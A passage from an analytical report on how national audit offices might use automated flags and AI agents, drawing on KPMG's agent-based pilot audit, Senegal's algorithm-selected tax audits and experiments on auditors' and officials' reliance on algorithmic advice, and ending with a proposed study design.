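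In a later article, *Preparing for a Digital Audit Workforce* (2026), Willig and Schreyer report that the four largest accounting firms expect AI agents to contribute 20% to 30% of a typical financial audit by 2029. The forecast comes from firms investing in the technology, but one of them has already tried it on a whole audit. According to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026), KPMG used more than 100 agents to audit a mid-sized UK-listed company in the FTSE 250 alongside its conventional audit. The agents gathered and analysed data and drafted conclusions. Staff set the agents' objectives, gave them information about the company and its earlier audits, checked their work periodically and challenged their conclusions.

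KPMG's UK head of audit said the agents sometimes asked better questions than the accountants and went deeper. In one area, an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents, and a person had to step in. That failure is worrying for public auditors because compliance audits consist largely of matching rules to documents. The praise comes from a firm that hopes to sell AI-based audits, and The Irish Times gives no count of what each audit found. KPMG did not rely on the experiment when it signed off the accounts, so the agents' mistakes could not affect the actual audit opinion.

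Running two audits side by side would be a good test for a national audit office, because the overlap between them helps to estimate what both missed. Suppose the conventional team finds 20 problems and the agents find 25, with 15 in common. If their misses are unrelated, the estimated total is:

$\frac{20 \times 25}{15} \approx 33$

Together the auditors and agents found 30 problems, so about three would remain. The real number is probably higher, since both are likely to miss some of the same problems. Sharing notes would make the estimate unreliable, and KPMG's agents did receive information from previous audits.

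### Selecting, contesting and learning from flags

The Indian plans are too recent to compare with the others. The remaining public cases differ in what flags are for, when the auditee can object and who learns from the result.

| Case | What flags or classifications do | When the auditee can object | Whether outcomes reach the tool's owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Brazil | Select tenders to examine | Possibly before the contract is signed | Yes for the 2023 monitoring, as a general report |
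| Healthcare audits, US | Select providers, with penalties often following | On appeal, after the penalty | Unclear |
| Energy audit, Netherlands | Support a finding about policy | When the office discusses its findings with the ministry | The office did its own analysis |
| AI agents, Switzerland | Would select entries and help draft reports | As in other audits | Possible, since auditors choose the tools and can log their use |

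The distinction between using flags to select cases and using them as evidence is not always clear in practice. The US tool officially only selected providers for audit, and a person was supposed to make a decision between the flag and any penalty. According to interviewees, that decision involved little professional judgment. An office could test whether its own flags only select cases by taking a sample of its findings, removing every reference to the software and checking whether the remaining evidence still supports them.

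Objections are also much easier to resolve early. When Alice raises an alert on an open tender, the public body can correct the notice or explain an unusual requirement before spending any money. The US providers could also contest their penalties, but some went bankrupt before they could do so. Early alerts can still cause harm, because delaying a tender can hold up a hospital's medicines even when the alert was a false positive.

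Objections also produce information that a tool's owners could use. A penalty overturned on appeal is probably a false positive that the office has already paid to investigate. But appeal records miss some errors, because some people never appeal. Suppose that 40 of 100 penalties are wrong, and that the providers behind 25 of those appeal and win. The records would suggest that 75 of the penalties were right, when only 60 were. The 15 wrongly penalised providers who did not appeal would then enter the training data as proven cases, and the tool would learn to flag others like them.

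## Which findings carry over to national audit offices

Most of the accounting experiments tested auditors from private firms, who judged the accounts of fictional companies. Auditors at national audit offices have different employers, powers and concerns. A finding about private auditors should carry over only if its cause is also present in national audit offices.

Searches in English and Indonesian found no experiment that measured how staff of a national audit office rely on flags or other algorithmic advice, but they did find surveys. *From sceptics to enthusiasts* (Alonso-Morales, Saez-Martín and colleagues) surveyed 557 auditors from Europe's national and regional audit institutions and grouped them by their readiness for AI. *Faktor Anteseden dan Pemoderasi Adopsi Big Data Analytics oleh Auditor* (Asbudi, 2025) examined what makes auditors at Indonesia's national audit board intend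 to use its analytics platform. *Auditor's Ability in Detecting Fraud* (Khomsiyah, Wilson and Mulyani) surveyed 160 auditors from the same board on skepticism, audit software and fraud detection.

Questionnaires are weak evidence of how much auditors rely on automated flags. The students in Skitka's flight experiment underrated their automated aid yet over-relied on it, so a public auditor who says she is skeptical of AI could still skip every unflagged payment.

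### What is different about the job

The effects in this table are inferences from how public audit works. Nobody seems to have measured them.

| Difference from a private firm | Likely effect on auditors | What could weaken or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| The auditee can't dismiss the auditor | They pursue more unwelcome flags | They return to the same ministry every year and need its cooperation |
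| The office publishes its reports | They check more before a flag becomes a finding | Fear of a public mistake may lead them to drop difficult cases |
| Legality counts as well as accuracy | They pursue more flags, because more of them lead to something reportable | They may accept an all-clear from a detector that tests nothing in the law |
| In some countries, a court of accounts can hold officials personally liable | They want stronger evidence before naming anyone | They may leave weak flags alone because a case takes so long |
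| Civil-service rules govern pay and promotion | A fruitless inquiry costs them less | A successful inquiry also earns them less |
| Investors have no shares to lose and so rarely a reason to sue | They have less need to follow a tool for legal protection | A parliamentary committee or a newspaper may ask the same questions as a lawyer |

The auditee's inability to dismiss the auditor is perhaps the easiest difference to overstate. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) recommends ways to improve audit offices' independence in practice, which suggests that legal guarantees are not always enough.

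At auditee A, 160 of the 1,158 flags (14%) were right. Suppose another 60 of the flagged payments were recorded correctly but broke a tender or budget rule. For a compliance auditor, 220 flags (19%) would then be right. If each follow-up costs €200, following up would be worthwhile for payments above about €1,050 instead of €1,450.

Personal liability matters later, when the auditor decides what to report. If the office considers a wrong finding against an official nine times as bad as a missed one, it should report only when it is at least 90% sure, which means odds of 9:1. A flag at A raises the odds that an entry is wrong to only about 1:6, so the documents would have to multiply those odds by about 56. An auditor in such an office has a strong reason not to report a flag by itself, but no comparable reason to look at unflagged entries, since nobody brings a case over an unnoticed payment.

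### Jurors and audit software

Investors can sue a company's auditors for negligence, and in the United States a jury may decide the case. Research on jurors gives some idea of the legal risk private auditors face when they use software, though the results appear to conflict.

In *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity*, jurors were more likely to find auditors negligent when AI had performed an audit procedure than when human auditors had. The difference was larger for complex tasks, and the researchers attribute it to how trustworthy the approach seemed. *Do Audit Data Analytics Influence Juror Perceptions of Audit Quality* (2023) reports that jurors considered auditors less negligent when they used analytic tools to test every transaction, because jurors took the tools as a sign of a better audit. If the auditors had already given an adverse opinion on the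 company's internal controls, jurors blamed the auditors less and the investors more, whichever method the auditors had used.

One experiment compared AI with human auditors, and the other compared testing every transaction with testing a sample. Jurors may favor software that checks more transactions but object to software that seems to replace the auditor's judgment. That would give a private firm reason to score the whole ledger and keep a person visibly in charge.

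Neither experiment covers the greatest risk for an auditor with a long list of flags, which is dismissing a flag on a payment that turns out to be fraudulent. A lawyer could show a jury the record of that dismissal. An auditor who drew a sample and missed the same payment would have left no record as damaging. This risk could lead private auditors to pursue flags they think are worthless, or lead their firms to raise the threshold so that auditors have fewer flags to dismiss.

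These experiments measured jurors' verdicts, which auditors may predict badly. But Gomaa and colleagues found that practitioners followed a decision aid more when litigation risk was high, which suggests that they do use tools as protection. This motive should be weaker at a national audit office, so auditors there may overrule a tool more readily, which could help or harm their audits.

### Public officials and algorithmic advice

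Police officers, like national auditors, work for the state and use their own judgment on individual cases. In *‘Just like I thought’*, researchers showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition. Explanations did not increase their trust.

The researchers conclude that officers don't trust AI blindly and may correct its mistakes, but that a fair system can't be expected to correct the officers' biases. The second point is more worrying for an audit office. An auditor who spots 60% of wrong payments alone can catch 92% with a detector that flags 80% of them, if their misses are unrelated and she pursues everything that either picks out. If she pursues all her own suspicions but follows only the flags that confirm them, she still catches 60%. If she also drops suspicions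 that the software doesn't share, she catches only the 48% that both pick out.

People can also follow advice selectively because it fits a stereotype. In two experiments on algorithms in public decisions, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In the second experiment, however, participants tended to follow predictions of low performance for teachers from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between algorithmic and expert predictions.

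Participants could have judged the advice poorly even though the study found no difference between the sources. If 40% had followed a mistaken prediction whichever source it came from, the comparison would still have shown no automation bias. The result on stereotypes suggests that an auditor could confirm weak flags on suppliers she already distrusts, such as small or foreign firms, and dismiss equally weak flags on firms she has known for years.

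### Tax audits chosen by an algorithm in Senegal

The best field evidence on officials who receive cases from an algorithm comes from tax inspection. Before 2018, tax inspectors in Senegal chose all the firms they audited. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when the tax administration used a risk score to choose about half of them.

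The score combined two kinds of indicator. Discrepancy indicators compared a firm's tax declarations with customs records, government contracts and reports from its trading partners. Anomaly indicators compared the firm with similar firms. The researchers used an open formula that inspectors could understand. For full audits at a firm's premises, the tax units chose half of the cases and the other half were selected by score. For desk audits, which one inspector carries out from the office, inspectors chose 45% of the cases, 45% were selected by score, and 10% were selected at random.

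The results of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) changed considerably between versions. The World Bank published the later results, and the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR) also issued them, but with different figures.

| Version | Algorithm's cases compared with inspectors' own | Evasion found |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 percentage points less likely to be started | Any evasion 5 points less likely, but required payments statistically equivalent |
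| 2025, World Bank | 17 points less likely to be conducted | 47% less |
| 2025, CEPR | 18 points less likely to be conducted | 89% less |

*Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) repeats the figures of 17 points and 47%, and a World Bank team has since verified that the code reproduces the results. That check can't show whether the researchers chose the right method. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from no clear difference in payments to 89% less evasion. In all three versions, inspectors carried out fewer of the algorithm's cases.

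Some of the shortfall in detected evasion may be due to audits that never took place. If inspectors conducted 80% of their own cases and 63% of the algorithm's, the algorithm's half would yield 21% less even if both sets of firms evaded equally. That is under half of a 47% shortfall, so the rest would have to come from the algorithm's firms evading less or inspectors working less hard on them. According to the 2022 version, inspectors could put less effort into the algorithm's cases because the experiment did not change their pay or careers. The law didn't allow the researchers to change inspectors' monetary incentives.

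Bachas and colleagues attribute the later results to inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. They estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately. The 2022 results support the data explanation. Audits selected by the score were more likely to uncover evasion than those selected by inspectors when the firm had third-party data, and less likely when it did not. Such data existed for only about 28% of taxpayers.

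A tax inspector works for the administration that collects the money, while a national auditor is independent of the ministry she examines. The inspector's success can be measured by the unpaid tax she finds, but an auditor's finding may recover nothing, for example when it concerns a breach of tender law. The inspector also deals with private firms that may hide their sales, so local knowledge of which firms are really busy is valuable, whereas the auditor usually has a legal right to the ministry's records. The Senegalese score selected whole firms, so it is more like a flag that an audit office uses to plan its audits than a flag on a single payment.

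An office that uses a score to select auditees should expect staff to neglect some of them, and shouldn't assume that the staff are wrong to do so. In a country with little data, staff may know things that the data don't contain.

Algorithms may be better suited to assessing property than to finding firms that hide income, because assessing a house is a more structured task. *Discretion versus algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment in Dakar, where an algorithm replaced officials' discretion in assessing property tax during Senegal's first digital property tax census. The researchers judge such a change by its accuracy, its fairness and whether people accept it, and they note that citizens may be reluctant to accept even a more accurate algorithm. For an audit office, matching payroll files is probably more like assessing property, while looking for fraud in a ministry with poor records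 is probably more like looking for hidden income.

### Do false positives make public auditors less skeptical?

Barr-Pulliam and colleagues found that auditors were less skeptical when more of a tool's flags were false positives. The main reason is that auditors have limited time, and following up on flags uncovers fewer real problems when more of the flags are wrong. The same reason applies in any office with a review budget. The effect may well be stronger at a national audit office, because uneven data from hundreds of auditees lead to more false positives.

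Whether a flag comes from an algorithm or a person may also matter. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) argues that people penalize algorithms more than humans for errors. In its experiment, a high but imperfect accuracy rate increased reliance on human advisers more than on algorithmic ones, particularly for reporting decisions as opposed to operating ones. Auditing is closer to reporting, so auditors may give a good but fallible detector less credit for its accuracy than they would give a similarly accurate colleague.

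The penalty for an inquiry that finds nothing is the part of the mechanism that could be weaker in national audit offices, because no client will complain about the bill. But the auditee may still complain about the disruption, and a supervisor with a parliamentary deadline may hold the lost hours against the auditor, as a private manager would.

There is perhaps an 85% chance that the effect exists in national audit offices, because it depends mostly on arithmetic and limited time, whoever employs the auditor. The size of the effect there is very uncertain, and so is whether consistent rewards would reduce it. Such rewards helped private auditors only when false positives were less common, and a public office may have few rewards to offer.

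### Do public auditors pursue inherited tests less?

In the Dutch experiment by Li and colleagues, auditors who inherited charts from a colleague wanted less additional testing than those who had helped develop them. The researchers attribute this to a weaker sense of ownership. The causes of that weaker ownership are clearly present in national audit offices, where a central data unit may build the detector, a vendor may sell it, or another country's office may share it.

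The inspectors' behaviour in Senegal fits this explanation, since they carried out the cases they had chosen themselves more often than the algorithm's. It also fits distrust of algorithms, or a sensible judgment that the algorithm's cases were poor. The random 10% of desk audits could help to separate these explanations. If inspectors neglected random cases as often as the algorithm's, they were probably avoiding cases they had not chosen. If they neglected only the algorithm's, distrust of the score would be more plausible.

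Results from Senegal resemble those for the memo in Li's experiment. For some desk audits there, inspectors received detailed third-party data and the main risks that the score had detected in the firm. According to the 2022 version, this made them more likely to start the audit but did not significantly improve what they found. Li's memo likewise made auditors more willing to raise the warning, without a clear increase in testing. Background information may help people take up a case that someone else selected, even if it doesn't help them solve it.

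Confidence that this finding carries over should be moderate, perhaps 65%. The cause is present in national audit offices and the field evidence supports it, but the accounting evidence comes from a single experiment with small groups and no central data unit. Legal duties might also reduce the effect, because an auditor who must test compliance with tender law can't ignore a suspicious tender just because someone else's test found it.

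### Do public auditors discount evidence from machines?

Commerford and colleagues found that auditors proposed smaller corrections to a bank's estimate when the evidence against it came from AI. Several mechanisms may contribute to this effect, and not all of them exist in a public audit office.

Of the reasons auditors discount AI evidence, avoiding conflict with the client is the most likely to be weaker in national audit offices. An auditor who wants to avoid a dispute with a bank can use the machine's supposed unreliability as a reason to ask for less. A dispute with a ministry can also be unpleasant, but the ministry can't switch auditors. The fear of explaining AI evidence to a jury is also mostly absent in these offices.

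National auditors could still discount automated flags for other reasons. Commerford and Holman expect people to judge evidence by its source when it offers very little detail, as a bare anomaly score does. Peecher and colleagues observed auditors self-protectively discounting AI-based advice after dwelling on their weakest skills, a reaction that doesn't depend on having a client or facing a lawsuit. A national auditor whose strength is reading contracts could feel just as threatened by a new data unit.

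The experiments on public decisions give little evidence that people generally discount algorithmic advice. Predictions about teachers were equally persuasive whether they came from an algorithm or an expert, and the police officers' responses depended on whether the advice matched their own view. However, neither group was auditing an estimate.

Whether the discount carries over to national audit offices probably depends on the task. There is perhaps a 60% chance that it applies to complex estimates, such as the future cost of public pensions or of cleaning up a nuclear site, because no document can settle the figure. The chance is perhaps 35% for flags on single payments, which auditors can often resolve by checking documents. The discount could still affect which flags an auditor opens, but no experiment on auditors has tested that directly.

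### A study an audit office could run

The least certain step in applying the experiments to public audit is whether auditors discount machine flags on payments. An office could test this with files from closed audits by telling some auditors that a flag came from software and others that a colleague raised it. One of those statements would normally be false. To avoid deceiving anyone, the office can have an analyst and the detector select suspicious entries independently, then use only the entries that both selected, so that either description is true.

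The study could work like this:

1. The office plants errors in a copy of last year's ledger. It prepares 24 files from entries that both the analyst and the detector selected, 12 with an error and 12 without.
2. Fifty auditors each review all 24 files, with six hours in total, or about 15 minutes per file.
3. Each auditor reads that the detector selected 12 of the files and that the analyst selected the other 12. The office assigns the descriptions at random, so that about half the auditors see each file under either one.
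4. For each file, the auditor closes the case or asks for more documents, which the office has ready. She then decides whether the payment was sound.

The main result is the difference in how often auditors ask for documents under the two descriptions. Each description would have 600 decisions, and because every auditor sees both, an auditor's general willingness to act largely cancels out. If auditors pursue about half the files and their responses to the description vary moderately, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. It would be about 28 points if the same 50 people each made only one decision.

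The office should count sound files and files with errors separately. Auditors would save time without missing anything by asking for fewer documents on flagged files, provided they did so only when the payment was sound. If they also did so when the payment was wrong, the office would lose findings.

The same study could also test the effect of inherited work with little extra effort. Before the review, half the auditors would help choose the detector's rules from a menu prepared by the data unit. All the auditors would then receive the same files, so the menu could include only choices that keep those files on the list. With 25 auditors in each half, the margin of error would be about 11 points, which is too wide to detect a small effect but narrow enough to detect one as large as the 28-point gap in the Dutch experiment.

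The study's result might not apply to borderline flags, because entries that both a person and a detector selected may be unusually suspicious. Half the files contain an error, far more than in a real list, and participants would know they were in an exercise. The study also leaves out unflagged entries, which would need a separate test with an unaided group.

The study would take about 50 working days of auditors' time, plus preparation. It would need only a pilot detector, so the gap Heyaca and Pallotta found between pilot projects and operational use wouldn't prevent it. Running it before a tool is in general use is also an advantage, because staff won't yet have formed habits. Sweden's audit office, by contrast, introduced Microsoft Copilot, a general AI assistant, throughout the organisation. After six months, its head, Gellerbrant Hagberg, concluded in *From Mystery to Practice* (2026)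 that the change was mainly a matter of employees' mindset. An office that first gave a new tool to only half its teams could test such a conclusion by comparing them with the other half.

A small office might not have 50 auditors to spare, but five offices could contribute ten each, since the main comparison is between two sets of decisions by the same auditor. The offices should agree beforehand on how large a difference would change their plans. If auditors' treatment of the two sources differed by only a few points, the offices could spend less on persuading staff to trust the detector and more on reducing its false positives.
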